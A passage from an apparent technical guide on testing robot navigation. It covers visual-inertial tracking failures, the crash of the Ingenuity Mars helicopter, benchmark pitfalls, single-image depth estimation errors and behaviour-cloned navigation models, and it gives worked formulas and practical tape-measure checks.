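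Newer detectors use neural networks and find many points even on plain walls. But *OTPL-VIO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these points couldn't be matched reliably between the two images from a stereo camera. Detecting many points is therefore poor evidence that tracking will work.

Dim light destroys points through blur, because the camera needs a longer exposure. When the camera turns, the length of the blur in pixels is roughly

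focal length in pixels × turning speed in radians per second × exposure time in seconds.

A camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, turning at 60 degrees per second, smears each point over about 3 pixels in a 5-millisecond exposure and about 16 pixels in a 30-millisecond exposure. The camera can amplify the image instead of lengthening the exposure, but this also amplifies noise, which can look like detail.

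Next, the software matches each point to the most similar one in the following image. Tiles, railings and ceiling panels make this difficult because many of their points look alike. If the tiles on a wall repeat every 40 pixels and the camera moves enough to shift the image by 40 pixels, each tile appears where its neighbour was, and the wall looks as if the camera had not moved. Many programs drop a point if its second-best match is nearly as good as its best. This prevents some errors but can leave very few points on a tiled wall.

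A lamp on the robot moves with it, so the same piece of rock changes in brightness as the robot approaches. Shadow edges slide across the rock and produce points that don't belong to any fixed place. Nearby surfaces may also be too bright while the rest of the tunnel stays black.

### Solving for the movement

Some matches are always wrong, so the software has to discard them. A common method is RANSAC (random sample consensus). It draws a few matches at random, calculates the movement they imply and counts how many other matches agree. After many draws it keeps the movement with the most support. For a single calibrated camera five matches are enough, so if a share w of all matches is correct, a draw is free of errors with probability w⁵. To have a 99% chance of at least one clean draw, the software needs

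N = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − w⁵) draws.

The method needs about 145 draws when half the matches are correct and about 14,400 when a fifth are. A small robot may not have time for 14,400 draws between images.

Moving people and vehicles can cause errors because this method picks the largest group of matches that agree. Ten people walking in different directions produce scattered movements that the software can reject. But a train pulling out beside the platform may fill most of the image with points that move together, and the software can then wrongly report that the camera is moving. Tests should therefore include a train or bus passing close to a stationary camera.

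The software then refines its estimate with the remaining matches. Let X_i be the estimated position of point i in space, u_i its position in the new image, and π the formula that projects a point in space onto the image. The software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

Σ |u_i − π(R X_i + t)|².

Position tracking depends on having points close enough that the camera's movement shifts them noticeably in the image. With the same focal length of 500 pixels, a sideways movement of 10 cm shifts a point 2 m away by 25 pixels, but a point 100 m away by only half a pixel. A single camera also can't determine the scale of the scene, because a movement twice as long in a room twice as large gives identical images. A second lens, an inertial sensor or an altimeter can supply the scale.

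Finally, the software adds the movement and its error to the track. A one-degree heading error puts the estimated position 1.7 m to the side after another 100 m. As with lidar, SLAM software can correct much of this drift when the device returns to a place it has already mapped. On EuRoC, a standard set of indoor drone recordings, Chen and colleagues report an average error of 11.2 cm for the tracker AirSLAM without this correction and 3.0 cm with it. A buyer should find out whether the test route returned to its start, because a delivery robot on a one-way trip through a new building can't use this correction.

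### Exposure at the doorway

The light at a doorway can change faster than a camera can adapt. Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, give the example of a car leaving a tunnel, where brightness may change by more than 120 dB (a factor of a million) within a second. A standard 12-bit camera covers at most 72 dB (a factor of about 4,000) in one image. These figures follow the camera engineers' convention, which counts a factor of ten in brightness as 20 dB, rather than the 10 dB used for the power of satellite signals. Automatic exposure can move the camera's range up or down but can't widen it, so a camera inside a dim hall may be unable to record both the hall and the sunny street outside in one image.

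Ordinary recordings are of little use for comparing exposure methods, because each image's exposure is already fixed. Gamache and colleagues instead recorded while walking with a camera backpack that cycled through six exposures, from 1 to 32 milliseconds. From these images they could calculate one for any exposure in between. To get a 9-millisecond image from an 8-millisecond one, for instance, they converted the pixel values to amounts of light, multiplied by 9/8 and converted the results back to pixel values. The calculated images differed from real ones by less than 1.78%.

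The team recorded 59 walks totaling 13.4 km, repeating one route six times over the day, and compared eight exposure methods. The classical kind performed best, even though several of the newer methods were designed specifically for position tracking. The comparison deserves some trust because the team hadn't developed any of the methods. But some of the recordings were made in a snowy forest in Quebec, so the results may not hold at a station entrance. A buyer can log the exposure time and the number of matched points while walking through the actual door in both directions, at noon and again after dark, when the hall may be brighter than the street.

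### What an inertial sensor can and can't repair

Many camera trackers also use an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains how the two worked together in Ingenuity, a small helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Its control system reacted to inertial estimates of its movement 500 times a second. A downward-facing camera took 30 images a second, and for each one the software predicted where known surface points should appear. It used the difference between their predicted and actual positions to correct the helicopter's estimated position, velocity and tilt. According to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024), the software also estimated the inertial sensor's constant errors, known as biases.

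Such predictions let the software search for matches only near the expected position, which helps with repeated tiles and fast turns. They also let it keep tracking through a few blurred images. In tests by Chen and colleagues on five indoor recordings with little texture, adding inertial data reduced the average error of their own tracker from 38 cm to 12 cm, and that of AirSLAM from 47 cm to 26 cm.

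Position estimates can become inaccurate during a long gap in the visual information. An uncorrected bias b in the measured acceleration causes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With a bias of 0.1 m/s², that is 5 cm after one second and 5 m after ten. An accelerometer also measures changes in speed, not speed itself, so it can't correct an error already present in the estimated speed when the visual information disappears.

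Bad visual data can even make a good inertial estimate worse. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, a fault lost one image after about 54 seconds, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. If the timestamps were off by one image interval, then at the helicopter's speed of about 4 m/s, each image showed the ground 13 cm from where the software placed it. The software kept correcting errors that didn't exist, and the helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees. It still landed safely, within about 5 m of its target. NASA credits this partly to generous stability margins and partly to a decision to ignore the camera in the last phase of descent.

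### The loss of Ingenuity

*The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) notes that radio signals take at least five minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so Ingenuity had to navigate by itself. Its software combined data from its camera, inertial sensor and altimeter. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the helicopter for NASA, designed the system to track features over flat, pebbly ground. Ingenuity was meant to make up to five flights in 30 days, but JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that it made 72 in almost three years and flew more than 30 times as far as planned.

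By the end of its mission, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity had reached a part of Jezero Crater with steep sand ripples and few visible features. SpaceNews quotes the team lead, Travis Brown, as saying the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on flight 70, though still within the range of past experience. On flight 71, the trouble triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times what its designers had allowed for, but appeared to be undamaged.

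Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the team work out where the helicopter was. It climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. The team restored contact the next day, and images that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

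In the sequence JPL considers most likely, the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple at a high sideways speed and abruptly pitched and rolled. This overloaded the blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. Vibration then tore off the rest of one blade, and the rotor drew so much power that communication failed.

An inertial sensor can't easily cover the 12 seconds between the loss of features and the landing. If the estimated tilt was wrong by one degree, the software would count about 0.065 m/s² of Mars's gravity as sideways acceleration. After 12 seconds without the camera, the estimated speed would be off by almost 0.8 m/s, and the landing gear was designed for about 0.5 m/s. JPL had also programmed the camera to switch off within a metre of the ground so that dust wouldn't disrupt the tracking. The rule was similar to the one that helped on flight 6, but it prevented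 any visual correction just before touchdown.

The slopes may have contributed. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes the Mars 2020 navigation method as relying on flat terrain. During a descent over a slope, points on the uphill side spread apart faster than they would on flat ground, so such a method can falsely register sideways movement. JPL had updated the software before flight 34 to reduce errors over uneven ground, but the software still needed visible features to track, such as pebbles, which sand dunes lack.

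Grip said that several scenarios fit the available data and that lack of surface texture was the most likely cause. The team first suspected that the blades had struck the ground but later rejected that idea. It also can't rule out that accumulated fatigue, or unseen damage from flight 71, made the blades break just before landing. The full technical report is in JPL's open repository.

Featureless sand was a known hazard on Mars. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes how rover operators manually point the camera mast towards ground with more texture. Ingenuity's navigation camera pointed straight down, so its operators could only choose where to fly. They accepted the risk knowingly, and a member of the team writes in The Space Review that most colleagues preferred to keep testing the limits of a technology demonstration rather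 than stop flying. That was a reasonable choice for a helicopter that had long outlived its planned mission, but it would hardly be reasonable for a drone above a crowd. For an ordinary operator, the lesson is that flight 71 was very strong evidence about sand ripples and should outweigh the 69 earlier flights.

### Trajectory error and lost tracks

Researchers usually summarise a whole track with the absolute trajectory error. After fitting the estimated track to the true one, they take the root-mean-square distance between matching positions:

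√( (1/N) Σ |p_i − q_i|² ),

where p_i is the estimated position, q_i the true one and N the number of positions compared. Software that loses track outputs no more positions, so they drop out of the sum unless somebody adds a penalty. If a robot gets lost 20 m into a 100 m route, the error may describe only those 20 m, and they are probably the easy part.

Averaging over several runs can also mislead when a tracker's failed runs are left out. Chen and colleagues compared trackers on ten recordings with changing light from UMA-VI, a collection made with a handheld camera rig in difficult lighting and in places with little texture. ORB-SLAM3, a widely used open-source tracker, lost track of its position or drifted badly on six of the ten. AirSLAM completed all ten. On the four recordings that both completed, AirSLAM's average error was 19.7 cm and ORB-SLAM3's was 37.5 cm. AirSLAM's average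 over all ten was 44.1 cm, which is higher than ORB-SLAM3's only because it includes the six recordings on which ORB-SLAM3 failed.

Chen and colleagues rightly give no average for ORB-SLAM3, because some of its runs were lost. A buyer who wants a single number can use the median error, counting every lost run as worse than any completed one. That median is about 16 cm for AirSLAM and about 35 cm for DROID-SLAM, another tracker. ORB-SLAM3 has no median figure because its median run was lost.

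### Results with changing light and plain walls

Trackers that do well on the easier EuRoC recordings do much worse on UMA-VI. These are the average errors from Chen and colleagues, all without correction at revisited places:

| Tracker | EuRoC, 11 recordings | UMA-VI, changing light, 10 recordings | UMA-VI, low texture, 5 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTPL-VIO (their own) | 8.1 cm | 25.5 cm | 11.6 cm |
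| AirSLAM | 11.2 cm | 44.1 cm | 26.0 cm |
| OKVIS | 13.7 cm | 75.1 cm | not listed |
| VINS-Fusion | 17.8 cm | not listed | 28.3 cm |
| DROID-SLAM | 18.6 cm | failed on 1 of 10 | not listed |

Light and texture don't explain the whole difference, because the routes also differ, and a person carried the UMA-VI cameras while a drone carried the EuRoC ones. UMA-VI also has true positions only at the start and end of each recording, so a track that went wrong in the middle and came back could still score well. EuRoC allows a better comparison, because its recordings V101 and V103 show the same room. AirSLAM's error was 3.3 cm on V101, which is easy, and 23.8 cm on V103, which is hard and has abrupt changes of light as well as faster flight.

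OTPL-VIO tracks straight lines as well as points, because even a corridor with bare walls has edges where the walls meet the floor and ceiling. This makes sense in buildings, but Chen and colleagues expect it to help less where there are few lines, so it would probably have helped Ingenuity little. They also tested the method themselves, and independent tests could give less favourable results.

A description of an environment can be a poor guide to how large the tracking error will be there. In tests on a wheeled platform, two indoor routes had the same description, low texture and changing light. The tracker VINS-Fusion was off by 0.57 m on the first route and 2.73 m on the second, while another tracker, PL-VINS, was off by 3.00 m on the first and 0.90 m on the second. A supplier's statement that a product "works in low light" would be about as poor a guide to its error.

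### Finding the severity at which tracking fails

A tester can take a clean recording and make it gradually worse instead of recording more difficult places. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, built software that adds rain, fog, darkness, lens dirt, cracks or missing images to existing recordings. They tried seven trackers in total, three on each of three datasets: a drive from the KITTI collection and indoor recordings from TUM and EuRoC.

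Fog is set by the visibility V, in metres. The share of an object's original light that reaches the camera from distance d is exp(−3.912 d/V), which is 2% when d equals V. The rest of the pixel's brightness comes from the fog.

The software then searches for the point of failure by bisection. The user sets an error limit, here 1.5 m, and a range of visibilities with a pass at one end and a failure at the other. The software tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which a pass turns into a failure, and repeats until the range is narrow enough. For ORB-SLAM3 at night in fog, the search took 8 trials, compared with 37 for testing every 5 m.

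ORB-SLAM3's error jumped from 0.30 m to 28.3 m when visibility fell from 24 m to 21 m. That drop in visibility reduces the light that arrives from an object 10 m away only from about 20% to 16%. Someone who had tested at 50 m and 24 m would have had no reason to expect such a large error. Photo-SLAM failed just as abruptly when images went missing. Its error was 0.22 m with 45% of them removed, and it lost track at 47%.

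A tracker that is more accurate in clear conditions can be less accurate in poor visibility. On the KITTI drive by day, ORB-SLAM3 had an error of 0.13 m and GigaSLAM 0.27 m. At night with 20 m of visibility, their errors were 30.3 m and 3.1 m. When visibility fell to 10 m, ORB-SLAM3 lost track, while GigaSLAM's error stayed at about 3.2 m. A small percentage change in error can also be misleading if the error was large to begin with. A cracked lens hardly changed DROID-SLAM's error indoors, but that error was already about 11 cm, compared with 1 cm for ORB-SLAM3.

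Health indicators can also improve as conditions get worse, which can mislead an operator who watches only one of them. When Hefny and colleagues added dirt to the lens, the number of matched points fell from 207 to 115, but the average number of images over which the software could follow a point rose from 106 to about 121. The average probably rose because the dirt hid the weaker points and left the durable ones.

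The study gives stronger evidence that cliffs exist than of where they occur. Hefny and colleagues ran the search for only two combinations of tracker and condition, both chosen because tracking had already failed in them. The KITTI test used just 200 images, and a neural network turned day into night one image at a time, which can cause flicker that a real night doesn't have. Bisection also assumes that a system which fails at one severity fails at every worse one. A few extra trials at severities below the cliff could easily check this.

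### Underground

Caves and tunnels combine darkness, repetitive rock and lamps carried by the robot. *Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments Under Sensor Degradation* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four trackers that use cameras and inertial sensors. The test recordings were made by four-legged robots with LED lamps during a robotics competition in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. The tests used eight stretches of active walking, about 22 minutes in all.

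The study changed the sensor settings one at a time and covered part of the image with artificial masks that imitate people and equipment. With 30% of the image covered, the error of OpenVINS reached 5.54 m. AirSLAM handled 30% coverage, but its error reached 2.80 m in the most extreme tests, with at least 80% covered. The error of ORB-SLAM3 stayed between 0.04 m and 0.15 m even at 90%. The study didn't vary the light or the rock, so it can't show how much either matters.

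The same system, ORB-SLAM3, failed on six of the ten UMA-VI recordings with changing light, so its resistance to obstructions evidently doesn't carry over to sudden changes in brightness. How systems rank under one kind of difficulty is a poor guide to how they rank under another. The masks also covered only the centre of the image, while a real crowd in a narrow passage may cover the edges too.

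Calibration also mattered. OpenVINS failed once the accelerometer's bias or noise exceeded about 2.5 times its normal value. AirSLAM and SchurVINS were sensitive to errors in the angle between the camera and the inertial sensor, which Zhu and colleagues varied by up to 2 degrees. A knock or a careless repair could cause such an error, so a robot that has already passed its test may need a short retest after maintenance.

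To account for lost tracks, Zhu and colleagues define a coverage ratio, the distance tracked before failure divided by the total distance. They also add 0.025 m of error for every second missing after a failure. This is better than ignoring the missing part, but the penalty is mild. A typical recording lasts about 165 seconds, so a tracker that fails halfway would collect roughly 2 m of extra error. In the missing half, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s covers about 40 m without a position estimate. A tracker that fails early could therefore score better than one that keeps going and drifts by 5 m. In their discussion, Zhu and colleagues compare the trackers by error and give no coverage figures, so before using such a ranking, a buyer would need to ask how much of each route every tracker completed.

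## Checking distances estimated from a single image

Infrared depth cameras and lidars measure distance, while ordinary cameras record only colour and brightness. To get distances from an ordinary camera, some developers use a trained model that estimates metric depth, the distance in metres to each point in an image, from a single picture. This needs no extra sensor and works in bright sun. But a single picture doesn't contain enough information to determine the distances, so the model also relies on what it learned in training, which may not apply in a new place.

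### Size and distance

For an upright object seen straight on,

image height = focal length × object height / distance.

A camera's focal length determines how large an object at a given distance appears in the image. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a 2 m door at 4 m and a 0.5 m model door at 1 m are both 400 pixels tall, so height in the image alone does not determine distance. The same ambiguity affects whole scenes, for example when a system tracks its position with a single camera.

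To choose between the two doors, a model has to rely on the usual size of the things it recognises. *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a car and a toy car, and of a room and a street. Such cues work well when objects have their usual size, but a child's playhouse is misleading and a blank wall provides no cue.

Typical distances differ between indoor and outdoor scenes. *UniDAC* (Ganesan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum at around 10 m for indoor scenes and 80 m for outdoor ones. A model that has learned the wrong range for a new place can underestimate or overestimate every distance there.

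### Structure, scale and stopping distance

An estimate can go wrong in two ways. The structure may be wrong, meaning that the relative distances don't fit the scene, or the scale may be wrong, meaning that every distance is off by the same factor. Let p_i be the estimated distance at pixel i and g_i the true one. A good single correction is

s = median of g_i / p_i,

and the corrected distances are s·p_i. If these are right, the model had only a scale error. One known length in the scene can then correct all the distances, but it can't repair a wrong structure.

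A scale error is enough to cause a collision. Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.58 m.

If the robot reacts when the distance to a wall is correctly estimated as 2 m, it stops 42 cm short of the wall. If the model overestimates every distance by a factor of 1.5, the wall is really 1.33 m away when the robot reacts, and the robot hits it at about 0.7 m/s. An overestimate by a factor of 1.27 is enough to remove the whole 42 cm margin. An underestimate is safer because it makes the robot stop early, but it may also keep the robot from going through a narrow passage.

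Zhan and colleagues provide some evidence that scale is harder to estimate than relative distance. They took an existing model that estimates which points are nearer, left it unchanged, and trained small additions to convert its output into metres. On indoor photographs from the NYU Depth V2 collection, using image features alone put 74.9% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Adding automatically written captions, which can name objects of familiar size, raised this to 78.1%. Fitting a scale and an offset to the true distances in each image instead raised it to 96.5%. The gap was much smaller on outdoor driving images, where even this fit reached only 82.4%.

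### From separate indoor and outdoor models to mixed training

Early depth models learned from one kind of place. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), a model trained on NYU's indoor scenes would fail on KITTI's driving scenes, and vice versa, because the two datasets differ in both scene scale and cameras.

Ganesan and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They compared three versions of a depth model called DAC, all with the same type of network but with different training images. These are the shares of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance:

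| Training images | Indoor test (ScanNet++) | Outdoor test (KITTI-360) |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor only | 85.4% | 24.5% |
| Outdoor only | 10.9% | 82.2% |
| Both | 65.8% | 70.8% |

Indoors, the outdoor version's average error was 141% of the true distance. An underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, so the model must have greatly overestimated many distances, which is more dangerous for a robot than underestimating them. The test images came from fisheye cameras and the training images didn't, but this was true for all three versions.

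Mixed training removed the worst failures but lowered accuracy somewhat in each setting. Ganesan and colleagues attribute this loss to trying to learn one scale for both domains. Their model, UniDAC, estimates structure and scale separately and reached 91.8% indoors and 83.6% outdoors. But it also uses a different network, and they trained the mixed version of DAC themselves because its developers hadn't released one. In a smaller experiment that changed only how scale was estimated, the separation added 1 percentage point indoors and 6 outdoors, so it probably explains only part of UniDAC's lead.

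Developers have since enlarged the mixtures of training data. For *MetricAnything*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 20 million images with distances, from more than 10,000 camera models. A recent model is therefore less likely to fail completely at the station entrance. The remaining failures are harder to find because they can affect one view in a room but not the next.

### Failure rates behind the average scores

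In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures image by image. They tested 11 recent model architectures on 4,406 images from seven public datasets. Seven of the architectures can run with or without the camera's true focal length and related parameters, so the researchers tested those both ways, for 18 evaluations in all. They counted an image as a failure if the estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance at fewer than half of its measured pixels.

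The study is a preprint by researchers at the camera maker Insta360. But none of the 11 models they tested is their own, and their average scores for four of the models are within 0.01 of those another team had published using the same procedure.

The lowest failure rate of the 18 evaluations was 7.7%, for a model called MoGe-3 with the true camera parameters. The highest was 44.0%. These are the results for MoGe-3 on each dataset:

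| Dataset | Scenes | Images | Average share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 | Failed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | Indoor rooms | 654 | 0.973 | 0.8% |
| KITTI | Driving | 652 | 0.926 | 0.3% |
| ETH3D | Inside and outside buildings | 454 | 0.927 | 5.5% |
| iBims-1 | Indoor | 100 | 0.927 | 4.0% |
| DDAD | Driving, several cameras | 1,000 | 0.852 | 1.9% |
| DIODE | Indoor and outdoor | 771 | 0.816 | 15.2% |
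| HAMMER | Tabletops at close range | 775 | 0.705 | 26.3% |

The average scores on KITTI and ETH3D are almost identical, at 0.926 and 0.927, but the failure rates are 0.3% (about 2 images) and 5.5% (about 25 images). Most of the lost score on KITTI comes from small errors spread over many images, while on ETH3D the estimates are very good for most images and badly wrong for a few. A robot needs the right distance in each image it acts on, so the risks can be very different even when the average score is the same.

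The 7.7% average gives each dataset equal weight, so the rows for datasets most like a buyer's own site are more useful to that buyer. The ranking of the best models also means little, because the 95% interval for MoGe-3, 4.4% to 11.3%, includes the 8.1% failure rate of its predecessor, MoGe-2.

### Right shape, wrong distance

The 18 evaluations produced 15,085 failures. In 78.8% of them, the structure was intact and only the scale was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call the structure intact if at least 90% of the pixels are within a factor of 1.25 after the median correction given above. With that correction, 98.3% of the failures would have passed.

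These percentages depend partly on the definition of failure. A scale error of more than 25% makes a whole image count as a failure, while a structural error does so only if it spoils half the pixels. The researchers therefore also split the squared logarithmic error into a scale part and a structure part, a method that needs no threshold. Scale accounted for 93% of the error on failed images, which supports the main finding. But the correction used the true distances in each image, which a robot doesn't have, so a correction in use would do worse.

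Structural errors are more common in some outdoor scenes. On DDAD, only 52% of the failures had intact structure. The hardest DDAD images show open ground, where a few rows of pixels can cover distances from about 8 m to more than 100 m. In some DIODE images with bare trees in front of a building, the models placed the building too close to the trees. Knowing one length wouldn't be enough to correct the errors in either case.

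### Empty tables, posters and close range

Jiang and colleagues identified 387 images on which at least 6 of the 11 models failed, even when given the true camera parameters. Of these, 218 came from the HAMMER dataset and 157 from DIODE. Of those 218 HAMMER images, 169 show an empty table.

HAMMER can be used to test whether objects in view help a model estimate scale, because a robot arm moved its camera along the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once without. On average, the models failed on 49% of the 371 images of empty tables and 30% of the matching images with objects. The objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 models. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers measured scale only on the background, so objects apparently also help a model estimate the distance to what is behind them.

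This is good evidence because the views match, but it comes from only six scenes. Even when the images contained objects, most models still failed on 49 of them, 40 of which came from a single scene.

On the 218 shared failures from HAMMER, 99.5% of the failing models' errors were overestimates. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. One version of MetricAnything gave correct distances on many images that the others got wrong, but its success may be luck, because it was the only model that tended to underestimate distances on HAMMER.

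Flat pictures seem to cause the opposite error. In four recordings of boards covered with posters or printed wrapping, nearly all the models underestimated distances, typically by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3. In an ordinary office recorded with the same camera, the models' average scale errors were at most about 12%. A poster may mislead a model because people can print a picture at any size. The recordings with and without posters followed different camera paths, so they don't prove that the posters caused the errors, but they justify testing in places such as a corridor lined with advertisements.

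A model may also fail at distances missing from its training data. DepthVLM, a model built on a vision-language model, failed on 11% of HAMMER images with a typical distance above 1 m and on all of those below 0.6 m. Its training data covered rooms and roads but no close-up tabletops. The lack of close-up tabletops is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because two other models trained on close-range images failed on HAMMER more often than MoGe-2, which was trained without a close-range tabletop dataset. A robot that docks or picks things up needs a separate test over the last metre of its approach.

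### The effect of camera parameters

A longer focal length makes a distant object look nearer, so a model needs to know the focal length or estimate it from the image. Models use it in several ways:

- Metric3D-v2 multiplies its network's output by the focal length divided by 1,000. If the focal length is 10% too large, so is every distance.
- DepthVLM first resizes the image so that its focal length becomes 1,000 pixels.
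- UniDepthV2 and UniK3D give the network the direction of the ray through each pixel.
- MoGe-2 and MoGe-3 produce a three-dimensional shape and then solve for how far to shift it along the camera's axis. A separate part of the network estimates the scale.

Metric3D-v2 multiplies its distance estimates by a factor proportional to the camera's focal length in pixels, so a simple programming error can make them badly wrong. If the software halves the width and height of an image to save time, the focal length in pixels also halves, and a program that keeps the old value will double every distance. Switching a phone to a wider lens without updating the value also makes distances too long.

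Using the true camera parameters reduced MoGe-3's failure rate on KITTI from 43.1% to 0.3%. Averaged over the seven datasets, the true parameters improved the scores of all seven architectures that can run without them. But on HAMMER, the failure rate of another model, FoundationGeo, rose from 27.2% to 30.7%. Models that multiply by the focal length or use ray directions still failed on many hard images with the correct parameters, so a wrong focal length can't explain those failures.

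### Comparing developers' figures

Ma and colleagues, who work for the carmaker Li Auto, say that their MetricAnything models generalise robustly and achieve state-of-the-art results. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the two versions of MetricAnything were indeed among the better models on average, but they still made dangerous errors on 9.0% and 10.8% of images with the true camera parameters.

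The scores developers publish for their own models are sometimes higher than the measured scores and sometimes lower. For one version of MetricAnything on DIODE, the published score is 0.798 and the measured score is 0.728 without camera parameters. With the parameters, the scores are 0.743 and 0.784. UniK3D scored 0.958 on KITTI, much higher than the 0.812 its developers had reported. Differences in how the images were prepared and which pixels were chosen could explain such gaps.

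MoGe-3 is a more serious case. Its developers published a score of 0.851 on KITTI without camera parameters, but Jiang and colleagues measured 0.553 with the public model and the official test program. The developers confirmed the discrepancy and were still investigating it when the preprint appeared. A buyer should therefore ask for results from the exact version on sale. None of the papers that introduced the 11 models gives a failure rate for depth, so the buyer will probably need to request one.

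### Checks with a tape measure

The first check is the focal length. A tester can place a 1 m rod upright and square to the camera at a measured distance of 2 m and count the pixels it covers. Rearranging the formula above gives

focal length = image height × distance / object height.

If a rod held parallel to the image plane, at a distance of twice its length, covers 400 pixels, the focal length is 800 pixels. The focal length in the software should match this measurement, taken with the same lens and image size that the robot will use.

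Next, the tester measures the distance from the camera to several objects almost straight ahead and divides each estimated distance by the measured one. For objects to the side, the two distances aren't directly comparable, because most of these models output distance along the camera's axis. For an object 30 degrees off the axis, a tape reading of 4 m corresponds to a depth of 3.46 m.

| Measured | Estimates with a scale error | Ratio | Estimates with a structural error | Ratio |
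|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.4 m | 1.4 | 1.0 m | 1.0 |
| 2 m | 2.8 m | 1.4 | 1.8 m | 0.9 |
| 4 m | 5.6 m | 1.4 | 2.4 m | 0.6 |

These made-up readings show the difference. Equal ratios mean that one factor would correct the whole view, while unequal ratios mean that it wouldn't.

The tester should then repeat the measurements in views that offer few or misleading cues, such as a bare wall, a cleared table, a wall of posters and an open floor. Another useful check is to leave the robot in place, remove the furniture and read the estimated distance to the same wall again. The wall hasn't moved, so any change in the estimate is an error. On the HAMMER dataset, adding objects shortened the estimates by about 11% to 19% on average, depending on the model.

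The average ratio can hide a bad result. Without camera parameters, MoGe-2 had almost no average scale error on HAMMER, but it failed on a third of the images because it overestimated some distances and underestimated others. The tester should record the largest and smallest ratios and the views that produced them.

A correction factor from one site may make distances less accurate at another. Metric3D-v2 consistently overestimated distances in DIODE by a factor of about 1.5 and failed on 99.9% of the images. Dividing by 1.5 would have fixed nearly all of them. On KITTI its distances were already right, and the same division would have made them about a third too short. Correcting the scale with a marker of known size at each site is safer if the marker stays in view. Some robots can also correct the scale from their own motion.

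Finally, the tester can compare the largest ratio with the maximum the robot can tolerate. In the earlier example, that maximum is 1.27 at 1.5 m/s. At 1 m/s, the robot would need only 0.8 m to stop, so the maximum would rise to 2.5. If the bare wall gives a ratio of 1.6, the buyer can lower the speed limit near it or add a sensor that measures distance directly.

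## Checking learned driving and navigation models

A tester can check a system's distance estimates with a tape measure. Some developers skip distance estimation and train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into movement, such as a steering angle or the next metre of a path. The tester can't check a steering angle with a tape measure, and so has to let the model drive and watch what happens.

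### Learning from recorded demonstrations

Most of these models learn by behaviour cloning. A person drives a car or robot while a computer records the camera images and the driver's actions. The developers then adjust the network's internal values θ to make

(1/N) Σ dist(f_θ(O_i, g_i), A_i)

as small as possible. Here O_i is a short series of images, g_i is the goal, A_i is what the driver did, and f_θ(O_i, g_i) is the movement that the network proposes. A network that only has to keep a car on the road can do without g_i.

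A robot can be given its destination as a photograph taken there. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five models that work this way. Each model receives the photograph and the latest camera images and outputs one or more points to drive to. Some models also estimate the distance to the goal.

A photograph of the goal is little use to a robot when the goal is far out of sight, so an operator first drives the route by hand and stores an image at regular intervals. The sequence of images serves as a map without coordinates. When the robot later drives on its own, the model estimates which stored image is nearest, and the robot heads for the next one. It stops when the last image seems nearest. The method works only if the model can tell the stored places apart and still recognise them after the light or the furniture has changed.

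### How small errors grow

Recorded demonstrations mostly show good driving. Suppose the driver always kept to the middle of a narrow corridor, and the network steers one degree too far to the left. After 10 m the robot is 17 cm off the middle. The left wall now fills more of the image than it did in almost any training image, so the network is likely to steer worse and take the robot still closer to the wall. The network's own steering has caused a domain shift, which can happen even in the building where the developers recorded the training data.

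The time a robot spends off course depends heavily on the length of the route. Suppose the network makes a serious error with probability ε at each step and never recovers from it. Over T steps, the robot then spends an average of about εT²/2 steps off course, as long as εT is small. If it always recovered at once, the average would be only εT. With ε = 0.001, an exact calculation for 200 steps gives about 19 steps off course without recovery and 0.2 with it. Doubling the route to 400 steps raises the figure without recovery to about 71. Real models recover from some errors, so they fall between these two cases.

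New surroundings can raise ε, the chance of a serious error at each step. If dusk raised it from 0.001 to 0.003, the share of 200-step runs without a serious error would fall from 82% to 55%. A developer who only compared the network's output with the driver's actions on recorded images would just see the error rate rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, because every recorded image shows the view from the driver's path. A buyer should therefore ask whether the model drove during the test (a closed-loop test) or only processed recordings (an open-loop test).

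Developers can also train a model to recover after leaving its route. In a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, the model moves by itself and an expert supplies the right action for each view it reaches, including views from off the route. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 240,000 such samples in the training data of StreamVLN, a model that follows written instructions. A tester can check whether a robot recovers by starting it 30 cm to one side of its route and turned by 15 degrees.

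### Simulated driving with up to three changes

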